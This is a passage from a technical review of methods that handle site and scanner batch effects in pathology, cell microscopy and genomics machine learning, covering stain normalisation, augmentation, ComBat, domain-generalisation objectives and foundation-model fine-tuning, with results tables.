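| None | 69.5 | 69.5 | 96.9 |
| Histogram matching | 61.7 | 55.4 | 99.9 |
| Reinhard | 62.1 | 64.4 | 92.4 |
| Macenko | 89.7 | 106.5 | 134.6 |

By this measure, Macenko's method moved the images away from the reference, although it increased the overlap between their colour distributions. Histogram matching gives each image the reference's distribution of colours, and it had the best colour scores for all three tissues. It had an advantage in this test because every image showed nearly the same tissue as the reference. In ordinary use, it could give a slide full of fat the colours of one full of tumour. Khan and colleagues compared images and did not train diagnostic classifiers, so their results don't show which method leads to better diagnoses.

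Results are mixed on whether stain normalisation improves accuracy. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026), pathology foundation models averaged 94.0% balanced accuracy on a stain-normalised set of colorectal images and 86.9% on the set without normalisation. In *NucFuseRank* (2026), which tests software that outlines cell nuclei, normalisation lowered the average score from 48.10% to 47.49%. Scores rose on three datasets, fell on four and hardly changed on three.

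Unlike these studies, Zhang, Wu and colleagues' *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) tested whether normalisation removes a shortcut, using lymph-node images from two Dutch hospitals. They trained classifiers on sets of 6,400 patches, first with tumour and normal tissue split evenly between the hospitals, then 75 to 25, and finally with all the tumour from one hospital and all the normal tissue from the other. In the test set, the link between hospital and tissue type was completely reversed. After training on the last split, classifiers built on ordinary foundation models had AUROCs near zero. Macenko normalisation improved the scores but did not solve the problem. This fits Howard and colleagues' finding that networks could still recognise hospitals, with an average AUROC above 0.85, after every normalisation method they tried.

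Zhang and colleagues' own method replaces the image with words. A general-purpose language model describes groups of patches, with instructions to report cells and tissue structure and leave out stain colour and brightness. Another model turns the descriptions into embeddings. On the lymph-node images, classifiers using these embeddings stayed almost perfect even when tissue and hospital were perfectly linked in the training data. The classifiers could not have learned from such data to rely on tissue rather than hospital, so that reliance came from the instructions and the language model's earlier training. On lung cancer slides, the method also lost accuracy as the link grew stronger, but less than the other methods did.

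### Colour augmentation

Colour augmentation varies the colours of the training images. The HED version separates each image by dye, changes the amount of each dye at random and rebuilds the image. The network trains on each patch in many colours with the same label, so colour predicts the label less reliably.

Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) ran the classic comparison in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*. They trained 760 networks on slides from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands for four tasks, including finding tumour in lymph nodes. They tested the networks on nine other image sets, one also from Radboud but with a different stain and scanner. The table gives AUROCs averaged over those nine sets, calculated from the published scores.

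| Normalisation | Flips and rotations only | Also distortion, blur, noise, brightness and contrast | Also light HED colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Macenko | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| A neural network trained to undo colour changes | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Normalisation greatly improved performance when the training images had no colour augmentation, but it did not improve average performance when they did. Networks trained with light HED augmentation and no normalisation ranked first overall. Colour augmentation lowered accuracy on Radboud's own test images by less than 1% on average. It adds no time when the classifier is in use, whereas Macenko normalisation took 111 minutes for one large slide.

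Hong's trial found a similar ranking with newer methods. The networks learned to detect tumour on slides from three hospitals and were tested on slides from a fourth. Average accuracy over five runs was 63.9% with no colour treatment, 78.0% with Macenko normalisation, 80.4% with light HED changes and 88.4% with strong ones. Results varied between runs by 6.6 to 14.7 percentage points in either direction.

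Hong's own method reached 93.9% and varied by only 1.6 points. For each group of training images, it searches for the realistic change of stain that causes the most errors, and trains the network on that. It uses 1,000 training images to estimate how large a realistic change can be. Hong argues that this guarantees, with at least 95% confidence, that a new hospital's stain will fall within the estimated range. But the underlying theorem applies to new images drawn from the same source as the 1,000, and those came from only three hospitals, so they provide little evidence of how much a fourth hospital's stain can differ.

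Tellez and colleagues trained each network on data from one laboratory, so site could not predict the label. Their results show that augmentation helps networks classify images with unfamiliar colours, a form of covariate shift. It should also weaken shortcuts based on colour, but it cannot stop a network from recognising a hospital by texture, sharpness or the mix of patients.

### How ComBat works

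ComBat adjusts measurements or embeddings instead of images. Researchers later adapted it from genomics to brain scans, according to *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024). Its model for feature *g* of sample *j* at site *s* is

$$y_{sjg}=\alpha_g+x_{sj}\beta_g+\gamma_{sg}+\delta_{sg}\,\varepsilon_{sjg}$$

Here α is the feature's overall average, *x*β is the effect of known variables such as age or diagnosis, and ε is random variation. The site adds a shift γ and multiplies the random variation by a scale δ. ComBat estimates these quantities and reverses the site's part:

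$$y^*_{sjg}=\frac{y_{sjg}-\hat\alpha_g-x_{sj}\hat\beta_g-\gamma^*_{sg}}{\delta^*_{sg}}+\hat\alpha_g+x_{sj}\hat\beta_g$$

The table shows this calculation for one feature, without shrinkage or known variables. Site A's average is 7 and site B's is 17, so their shifts from the overall average of 12 are −5 and +5. Site B's values are twice as spread out as site A's, and the scales relative to the typical spread of the two sites are 0.63 and 1.26.

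| | Healthy | Healthy | Diseased | Diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, before | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Site B, before | 11 | 15 | 19 | 23 |
| Site A, after | 7.3 | 10.4 | 13.6 | 16.7 |
| Site B, after | 7.3 | 10.4 | 13.6 | 16.7 |

Before the correction, every healthy person at site B had a higher value than every patient at site A. Afterwards, the sites matched and the difference between healthy and diseased people remained.

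Real batches are often small, so an estimated shift may be mostly noise. ComBat therefore pulls each feature's estimate towards the site's average shift over all features, $\bar\gamma_s$:

$$\gamma^*_{sg}=\frac{n_s\tau_s^2\,\hat\gamma_{sg}+\delta_{sg}^{2}\,\bar\gamma_s}{n_s\tau_s^2+\delta_{sg}^{2}}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of samples from the site, and $\tau_s^2$ measures how much the shift varies between features. Suppose a feature's own estimated shift is 3, the site's average shift is 1, $\tau_s^2$ is 0.25 and $\delta_{sg}^2$ is 1. With four samples ComBat uses a shift of 2, and with 40 samples it uses 2.8. It shrinks the scales in a similar way.

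### How correction removes real signal

The correction worked in the first example because both sites had equal numbers of healthy and diseased people. In the next table, the sites have identical instruments. Healthy people always measure 10 and diseased people always measure 14, but most of the diseased people are at site B, so site A averages 11 and site B averages 13. The correction treats that difference as a site effect and moves both averages to 12.

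| | Site A, healthy | Site A, diseased | Site B, healthy | Site B, diseased | Diseased minus healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | |
| Before | 10 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| After | 11 | 15 | 9 | 13 | 3 |

The correction has removed a quarter of the real difference, and healthy people at the two sites now differ by 2, although they were identical before. If all the healthy people had been at site A and all the diseased people at site B, everyone would measure 12 after the correction, and the difference between the groups would disappear. In general, shifting the averages leaves a share 1 − V² of the real difference, and confounding multiplies the effective sample size by the same factor. This may be one reason ComBat lowered Carretero and colleagues' scores more often than it raised them.

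### Correction that uses the labels

Researchers can protect the disease signal by including the diagnosis among the known variables *x*. ComBat then estimates the site's effect by comparing people with the same diagnosis. For the data in the last table, it would estimate no site effect and leave the values unchanged.

A correction that uses each person's diagnosis leaks the label to the classifier. Suppose the averages are 10 for healthy people and 14 for diseased people, and a site has no shift but a scale of 2. If someone there measures 12 and is labelled "healthy", the corrected value is (12 − 10)/2 + 10 = 11. If the label is "diseased", it is (12 − 14)/2 + 14 = 13. The correction moves the same measurement towards the average for its label. A test on such data overstates accuracy, and nobody could apply the correction to a new patient, because it requires the diagnosis that the classifier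 is supposed to predict. *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* notes that researchers still commonly correct data this way. The dispute over the retracted cancer microbiome study was about whether a supervised normalisation had leaked the cancer type less directly.

Nygaard and colleagues found a related problem in searches for genes that differ between groups. Any error in the estimated site effect shifts all of a site's samples together. If the groups are unevenly spread across sites, part of that error becomes a difference between the groups, which then appears real in a later analysis that ignores the sites. With five healthy people per patient at one site and five patients per healthy person at the other, the usual test statistic is too large by a factor of 1.8, and about 14% of genes with no real difference would pass a test meant to admit 5%. Adding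 samples doesn't reduce this factor, because it depends only on the imbalance.

One reanalysis used data from an experiment comparing a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two. After ComBat correction with treatment as a known variable, 2,011 genes appeared to differ. Including the batch in the statistical test instead reduced the count to 11. The true number could be higher, since such an unbalanced design makes real differences hard to detect. In a less unbalanced example from the original ComBat paper, the counts were 1,003 with ComBat and 377 with the batch in the test. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* calls including the batch in the analysis "one-step" correction.

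### Correction that uses the test data

A correction can also inflate scores without using any labels. If researchers run ComBat on the whole dataset before cross-validation, the test samples influence the shifts and scales it estimates for each site. It is safer to estimate these on the training folds and apply them unchanged to the test fold.

When the test fold is a new site, the training folds provide no way to estimate its shift. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) therefore splits the 50 images from a new scanner into halves. It fits each correction on one half without labels, tests it on the other, then swaps the halves. With one exception, no method is scored on images it was fitted to. The result applies only to hospitals that can collect a batch of images before they start using the classifier.

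A batch used to align a clinic's average with the training average must have a mix of patients similar to that in the training data. Suppose healthy people measure 10 and diseased people 14. If half the people in the training data are diseased, the training average is 12. A clinic with an identical instrument and 5% diseased patients has an average of 10.2. Aligning the averages would add 1.8 to every patient's value, almost half the difference between health and disease. A researcher who tested the correction on a balanced sample from the clinic would miss this error, because that sample would already average 12.

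### Why a new site needs reference samples

Suppose a new site has supplied only one value, 14. The person could be diseased and the instrument normal, or the person could be healthy and the instrument reading 4 too high. The model has one measurement and two unknowns, β and γ, so no calculation can separate them. Data from more patients would help only if someone knows or assumes how many of them are diseased.

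Macenko's method can normalise a single slide from an unknown laboratory, so it seems to avoid this problem. But it assumes, in place of a reference measurement, that the darkest parts of every slide should contain the same amount of dye.

Reference samples measure a site's effect directly. If a sample known to measure 10 reads 14 at the new site, the shift is 4. One sample can reveal a shift, but estimating a change in scale takes several. Biologists who photograph cells can include reference samples in every experiment. In the JUMP dataset, a large public collection of cell images, every plate of test compounds includes the same eight active compounds and some wells with only the solvent (*Conditional Neural Optimal Transport for Predicting Cellular Phenotypes from Molecular Structure*, 2026). The laboratories also ran a plate of 302 shared compounds with every batch.

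A common correction, called sphering, finds the transformation that makes the solvent wells' features uncorrelated and equally variable, then applies it to the other wells. In *Integrating chemical structures as treatments improves representations of microscopy images*, sphering each plate separately substantially improved every representation tested. Hospitals have no equally simple control, although pathology departments could stain slices from a shared block, as 66 laboratories did in Khan and colleagues' study.

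Caruzzo and Ye (2025), in *CellPainTR*, trained a network on cell measurements from many sources and applied it unchanged to a dataset from a new source. They report that it outperformed corrections fitted to that dataset. Such a network can succeed without measuring how the new laboratory's data differ if the differences resemble those in its training data.

### Results in cell microscopy

The JUMP images come from Cell Painting, a technique that uses six dyes to colour eight parts of the cell. Researchers treat cells with a compound and record how their appearance changes. *Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling* (Arevalo, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared ten corrections in five settings. The easiest had 302 compounds and one laboratory, and the hardest had 82,412 compounds, five laboratories and three types of microscope.

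Harmony and Seurat RPCA were consistently among the best methods. Harmony groups similar profiles from different batches and corrects each group separately. Seurat RPCA finds pairs of profiles from different batches that are each other's nearest neighbours, and uses the differences between them to correct the data. ComBat usually did little better than no correction. It applies the same shift to every profile from a laboratory, which may be too simple when a change of microscope affects some cells more than others. In the settings with many compounds and several types of microscope, no method removed the batch effects adequately.

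*Scalable Batch Correction for Cell Painting via Batch-Dependent Kernels and Adaptive Sampling* (Ravi, Vadvalkar and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for two similar settings, including scores for its own method, BALANS. BALANS replaces each profile with a weighted average of similar ones, and measures similarity separately for each batch. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Method | 302 compounds: batch effects removed | 302 compounds: biology preserved | Over 80,000 compounds: batch effects removed | Over 80,000 compounds: biology preserved |
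|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| ComBat | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Harmony | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Seurat CCA | 0.65 | 0.48 | over 12 hours | over 12 hours |
| BALANS | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

The better methods removed many of the batch effects but made the biology only slightly clearer. This is partly because one of the four biology measures was close to 1 for every method, even with no correction, so it could hardly improve.

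Correction within a single laboratory can be much more effective. In *Advancing morphological profiling with self-supervised learning*, Abdelmoula, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) tested whether a compound's profile in one batch could be matched to its profile in another. They combined sphering, Harmony and a rescaling of each plate. For 669 compounds with two copies each, the share matched rose from 11.4% to 61.1% with embeddings from the foundation model DINOv2, and from 3.9% to 42.4% with conventional measurements of cell shape and texture. Aligning data from different laboratories proved harder.

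The laboratories in these experiments had deliberately tested shared compounds, so in the 302-compound settings the compound and the laboratory were almost unrelated. Hospital data rarely offer this advantage. Arevalo and colleagues found that biological patterns could persist despite strong batch effects in these settings, provided the batch was not confounded with what the researchers wanted to study.

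## Remedies applied to training

Researchers who cannot balance or correct their data can change what training minimises. Plain training minimises the average loss over all samples, so the model learns to use the site wherever the site predicts the label. Four well-known alternatives also use the record of each sample's site. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared all four with plain training.

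### Four training objectives

Domain-adversarial training adds a second classifier that learns to predict the site from the embedding, while the rest of the network learns to make that prediction fail. Let $L_y$ be the loss for the label and $L_s$ the loss for the site. In the form that Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, use for any confounder, the objective is

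$$\min_{\theta,\,\psi_y}\ \max_{\psi_s}\ \left[L_y(\theta,\psi_y)-\lambda L_s(\theta,\psi_s)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights that produce the embedding, $\psi_y$ and $\psi_s$ for the weights of the two classifiers, and λ for the importance of hiding the site. A gradient reversal layer between the embedding and the site classifier passes the embedding on unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on its way back. The site classifier therefore gets better at recognising the site, while the embedding changes to make the site harder to recognise.

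Training a model to hide the collection site in its embeddings assumes that label rates are similar at every site. If the rates differ, hiding the site forces the model to make errors. A variant avoids this by matching embeddings across sites only among samples with the same label, but it requires samples with every label from every site.

CORAL has no second classifier. It penalises differences between sites in the mean μ and covariance *C* of the embeddings:

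$$\Omega=\sum_{a<b}\left(\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2+\lVert C_a-C_b\rVert_F^2\right)$$

If a scanner adds the same vector to every embedding, its embeddings differ from those of other scanners only in their mean, and CORAL's penalty pushes the network to remove the offset. But CORAL assumes that label rates are similar across sites. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for everyone else. Its mean is 0.342 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH, so CORAL penalises it even though it identifies the disease perfectly.

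Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is best at every site. The usual version multiplies the network's output by a number *w* and checks whether moving *w* away from 1 would lower the loss $R_s$ at any site:

$$\min_f\ \sum_s\left[R_s(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_s(w f)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) assumes that useful features have the same relationship to the diagnosis at every site, and that the relationship for misleading features varies between the training sites. The first assumption fails when prevalence differs between sites. A faint shadow that indicates a 51% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai indicates a 2.4% chance at the NIH, so no single classifier based on the lungs is best at both.

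Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, by giving more weight to groups with larger losses. Its effect depends on how researchers define the groups. For example, suppose two models use no information from the lungs, and one gives every patient a 34.2% risk of pneumonia while the other gives each patient the prevalence at their own hospital. Both have a log loss of 0.93 bits at Mount Sinai and less at the NIH, so group DRO with hospitals as groups rates them equally. With a group for each combination of hospital and diagnosis, the second model has a loss of 6.4 bits on NIH patients with pneumonia, while the first model's worst loss is about 1.5 bits. Group DRO then discourages use of the hospital, but it needs some patients in every group.

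None of the four can separate disease from site if one hospital supplies all the positive cases and another all the negative ones.

### DomainBed and WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test system called DomainBed and used it to train 45,900 networks. They compared nine methods on seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. They held out one domain at a time, tried 20 random settings for each method, and repeated the whole study three times. Plain training matched or beat the best published methods. On one collection, its average accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result.

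Some of that advantage probably came from using a larger network than most earlier studies had. The comparison also provides little evidence about shortcuts, because in six of the seven collections the domain changed how images looked but probably not how they related to the labels. The exception was a set of artificially coloured digits.

*WILDS* (2020) made a similar comparison on real data, including two tasks with site effects. In Camelyon17, the network has to detect tumour in small image patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. In RxRx1, it has to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments cells received, using microscope images from 51 experimental batches. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) lists the sizes of the datasets.

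| | Camelyon17 | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 302,436 patches, 3 hospitals | 40,612 images, 33 batches |
| Validation | 34,904 patches, 1 hospital | 9,854 images, 4 batches |
| Test | 85,054 patches, 1 hospital | 34,432 images, 14 batches |

Plain training again scored highest. At the Camelyon17 test hospital it averaged 70.3% accuracy, against 68.4% for group DRO, 64.2% for IRM and 59.5% for CORAL. Repeated runs of each method varied by 6 to 8 points, so the order there is uncertain. On RxRx1, plain training scored 29.9%, CORAL 28.4% and IRM 8.2%.

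The Camelyon17 and RxRx1 tasks mainly test whether a network can cope with unfamiliar images. The Camelyon17 sets contain equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, and every RxRx1 training batch contains every treatment, so the site gives little or no help in predicting the label. A method that fails to beat plain training on these tasks could still reduce a network's reliance on the site in data where the site does predict the label.

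### How the validation site changes the ranking

Adversarial training, CORAL and IRM each have a weight λ, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training. If one of them scores below ordinary training, its developers either chose a harmful weight or left 0 out of the options. The ranking of methods therefore depends on how developers choose settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who compared three rules for choosing them, argue that a method without such a rule is incomplete.

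- Developers can validate on held-out samples from the training sites. This assumes that the new site will resemble them.
- They can hold out each training site in turn and average the results. This treats the sites as a sample from a larger population, and requires an extra training run for every site.
- They can validate on samples from the test site. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 such checks per method for comparison, but do not consider this a valid benchmark.

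Choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy is risky when the site predicts the label, because the validation samples contain the same shortcut. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that versions of a network with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test domain, and attributed many of the low scores in DomainBed to this. Bender and colleagues' biased classifiers would have been chosen for the same reason.

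A separate validation hospital, as in Camelyon17, avoids this problem but makes the choice depend on one hospital. Suppose a penalty raises accuracy from 70% to 80% at a hospital with an unusual stain but lowers it from 90% to 87% at one with a familiar stain. Developers would keep the penalty if they validated at the first hospital and drop it if they validated at the second. RxRx1 reduces this risk by using four validation batches.

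In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), networks adapted to unlabelled test images by training on their own predictions. This improved results on Camelyon17 but not on RxRx1, where the test set mixes many batches and has no single shift to adapt to.

By 2026, foundation models had made tumour detection in lymph-node patches much easier. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the language-based embeddings, also trained linear classifiers on features from ordinary foundation models, using slides from one of two Dutch hospitals, and tested them on slides from the other. With Virchow2, the AUROC was 0.993, almost the same as when the training slides came from both hospitals. The images came from the related CAMELYON16 collection, so the score is not directly comparable with the WILDS results.

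Domain-adversarial training did not help when Zhang and colleagues added it to six foundation models on lymph-node and lung slides. It lowered the AUROC at unseen sites in 9 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.026. Cell images remain harder to align across laboratories than lymph-node patches, and Abdelmoula and colleagues still had difficulty with them in 2026.

### Disentanglement under strong confounding

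Müller and Berens tested training methods on data with a strong shortcut. They used three datasets:

- handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the confounder was thin or thick writing
- chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the confounder was the patient's sex
- retinal scans, where the task was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) and the confounder was an artificial filter that imitated noise from the scanner.

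In the main experiment, 95% of the training images followed the shortcut, which corresponds to a correlation (φ) of 0.9 between the confounder and the label. The confounder was unrelated to the label in one test set, and the correlation was reversed in another.

Feature disentanglement splits the embedding into a part $z_1$ for the disease and a part $z_2$ for the confounder. Training minimises the classification loss for both, plus a penalty λ*D*($z_1$, $z_2$) for dependence between them. Müller and Berens compared three penalties. Distance correlation measures whether images that are far apart in $z_1$ are also far apart in $z_2$. MINE uses an extra network to estimate how much information the two parts share. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares their distributions.

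They also tried adversarial training and rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations more often. The table gives AUROCs on the reversed test sets. The last column shows how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier could recover the patient's sex from the part of the X-ray embedding used for the disease. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans | Sex recovered |
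|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| MINE | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| MINE, rebalanced | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% |
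| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |
| MMD, rebalanced | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% |

Every method improved on plain training, but rebalancing alone gave most of the improvement. Adding distance correlation made a clear difference only on the retinal scans, and even there the scores for rebalancing varied by 0.09 between runs. On the X-rays, adversarial training with rebalancing did worse than rebalancing alone. Müller and Berens favour distance correlation with rebalancing, partly because it also removed most of the information about sex. MINE did equally well without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes.

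The loss of accuracy from enforcing invariance may explain why distance correlation needed rebalancing. When 95% of images follow the shortcut, a part that predicts the disease and a part that predicts sex cannot be independent, so the penalty conflicts with accuracy. Rebalancing removes the correlation and therefore the conflict. MINE's success without rebalancing does not fit this explanation. MMD has a simpler weakness. It is zero whenever the two parts have the same distribution, even if one is a copy of the other.

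How much the methods helped depended on the share of images that followed the shortcut. On the digits, no method helped much until that share exceeded 85%. On the retinal scans, gains appeared at about 90% and reached 0.4 to 0.5 at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%, but adversarial training without rebalancing got worse above 90%.

None of the confounders was a real site, and each experiment had only one known confounder. A network can usually recognise a hospital in many ways, and if it can no longer use one of them, it may switch to another.

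### Making task models agree across scanners

Some newer methods train on the same tissue scanned on different machines, so that a network can learn directly what a change of scanner does. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, applied this to classifiers built on eight foundation models, using 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients. They left the foundation models unchanged and added two terms to the classifier's loss:

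$$L=L_{\mathrm{class}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{embedding}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{score}}$$

The embedding term pulls together the embeddings of two scans of the same tissue patch and pushes apart those of patches from different patients. The score term is the average squared difference between the predictions for two scans of the same slide.

The main task was to predict survival in colorectal cancer. The test used more than 2,800 patients from a separate trial. Each patient had one slide prepared and scanned in Britain and another stained in Norway and scanned on five machines. With ordinary training, two images from the same patient received the same classification (good or poor outcome) 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the foundation model. With the extra terms, agreement exceeded 93% for six of the eight models.

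A classifier could reach perfect agreement by giving every patient the same label, so accuracy matters too. Accuracy also improved in this separate trial, which measured it with the c-index, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to the patient who dies sooner. The c-index rose significantly for every foundation model except Virchow2.

The second task was to predict whether early colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. In 290 patients from 21 Dutch hospitals, none of which had supplied training slides, accuracy improved for all eight models. With Virchow2, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.73 and agreement between scans rose from 80% to 97%. Henriksen and colleagues scanned the Dutch slides on two machines they had also used for training, so this test covers new laboratories but not new scanners. The task also had no separate group of patients for tuning, which makes the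 gains less certain.

The score term produced most of the gain in agreement. The embedding term alone had modest and inconsistent effects, perhaps because later layers can amplify any remaining difference between scanners. Very large values of λ reduced accuracy, and the best value ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the model and task. The method requires paired scans for training, but the finished classifier needs only one scan.

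### Fine-tuning the foundation model itself

Developers can also correct the foundation model once, so that every classifier built on it benefits. SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, adds small trainable adapters to a foundation model and trains them on the PLISM slides of matched tissue. For each patch *i* under one combination of scanner and stain, the model has to pick out the same patch among 900 candidates under another combination. Without some extra weighting, the loss is

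$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{900}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between patch *i* and candidate *j*, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close matches. All the candidates share one scanner and stain, so recognising these does not help.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports similar gains for ten foundation models. The developers released two of the fine-tuned models, Phaet (from Phikon-v2) and Mascaret (from Midnight-12k), but have not published the method. The table compares the two approaches on five models. The index is PathoROB's robustness index, averaged over three datasets, and its starting values come from SPECTRA. For SPECTRA, the accuracy columns give the change in average AUROC on 38 tumour classification tasks. For the unpublished method, they give the change in average score, in points out of 100,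 on 63 slide-level tasks.

| Model | Index before | Index, SPECTRA | Index, unpublished method | Accuracy, SPECTRA | Accuracy, unpublished method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 (Phaet) | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.806 | +0.038 | +1.7 |
| Midnight-12k (Mascaret) | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.924 | +0.026 | +3.4 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.908 | +0.023 | +1.7 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.917 | +0.017 | +2.4 |
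| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.918 | +0.009 | +1.4 |

Across the seven models tested with SPECTRA, the index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the developers also used the index to decide when to stop training. The accuracy gains do not have this problem, but neither study measured diagnostic accuracy at unseen hospitals, where only the gain in robustness is established. The Phaet and Mascaret developers acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how well performance on a particular task holds up when the site changes.

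SPECTRA also made predicted probabilities less reliable for four of the seven models. On one set of tumour patches from the Cancer Genome Atlas, it lowered scores in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. The models may have lost a shortcut, since hospital and cancer type are closely linked in that archive, or they may have lost real information about the tissue. The experiments cannot distinguish these explanations.

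The study of Phaet and Mascaret also suggests a limit to methods like CORAL that align only the final embeddings. The developers tested how well H-Optimus-0 could match patches of the same tissue across scanners, using features from successive layers. After fine-tuning, the model reached the same matching quality about eight layers earlier, and its final score rose from 0.91 to 0.99. They conclude that aligning the final features can reduce the scanner's effect but not remove it.

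Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained adapters with strong image augmentation instead of matched scans in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*. The resulting embeddings showed fewer signs of which dataset an image came from, but the team says only that the embeddings "may" be more robust across sites.

### Embeddings made from words

Zhang and colleagues' method, GLMP, turns written descriptions of tissue into embeddings. These contained less information about the site than the embeddings of any ordinary foundation model they tested. A classifier could identify the hospital from GLMP's lymph-node embeddings with 62% accuracy, compared with almost 100% for Virchow2's and 50% for guessing. The hospital became much easier to identify when the team told the language model to describe the staining as well, which supports the idea that the instructions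 filter out information about the site.

Unlike the two fine-tuning studies, this one measured accuracy at unseen sites. On lung cancer slides from three suppliers, GLMP had the highest AUROC at suppliers absent from training (0.891, against 0.881 for H-Optimus-1). On the lymph-node slides it scored 0.971, below all seven pathology models (0.980 to 0.993). Hiding the site thus helped slightly on the lung task and hurt slightly on the lymph-node task, but neither difference is firm because the tests used only 30 lung slides and 56 lymph-node slides. Replacing GLMP's language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash lowered accuracy on the lymph-node task from 91% to 74%.

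### Larger and more varied pretraining

These methods may become unnecessary if training on enough slides from enough laboratories makes foundation models robust. The best evidence for this comes from *Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026), which trained a network with 2 billion parameters on 5.5 million slides from two German hospitals and the Mayo Clinic. The network's robustness index on PathoROB's lymph-node images was 0.940, compared with 0.785 for its predecessor and 0.799 for Virchow2. It also had the best average accuracy on tissue and molecular tasks.

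Scale may not explain all of the improvement, because Alber and colleagues also changed the training method. Hibou-L was trained on more than a million slides, yet in the survival task of Henriksen and colleagues, ordinary classifiers built on it had the lowest agreement between images of the same patient, about 75%. The team could also identify the scanner from the embeddings of all eight models it tested, with at least 98.6% accuracy on patients from a different trial. Atlas 2, which was not among the eight, scored only 64.5 out of 100 on a benchmark of how consistently models represent the same tissue across scanners and stains, although this was the best result in the comparison.

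Fine-tuning can reach a similar level of robustness with much less training. Averaged over PathoROB's three datasets, the robustness index is 0.928 for Atlas 2 and 0.924 for Mascaret, which scored 0.759 before fine-tuning. All of SPECTRA's selected versions needed 200 training steps or fewer.

Pretraining also cannot remove a link between site and label in the data that a hospital later uses to train a classifier. Alber and colleagues' main comparison covers the index and benchmark accuracy but does not test classifiers trained on data with such a link. Until someone runs that test on Atlas 2, its high index is a reason to expect smaller losses but does not rule them out.

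Larger pretraining can also be combined with fine-tuning. Of the ten models in the Phaet and Mascaret study, GenBio-PathFM had the highest index before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning still raised it from 0.886 to 0.918.
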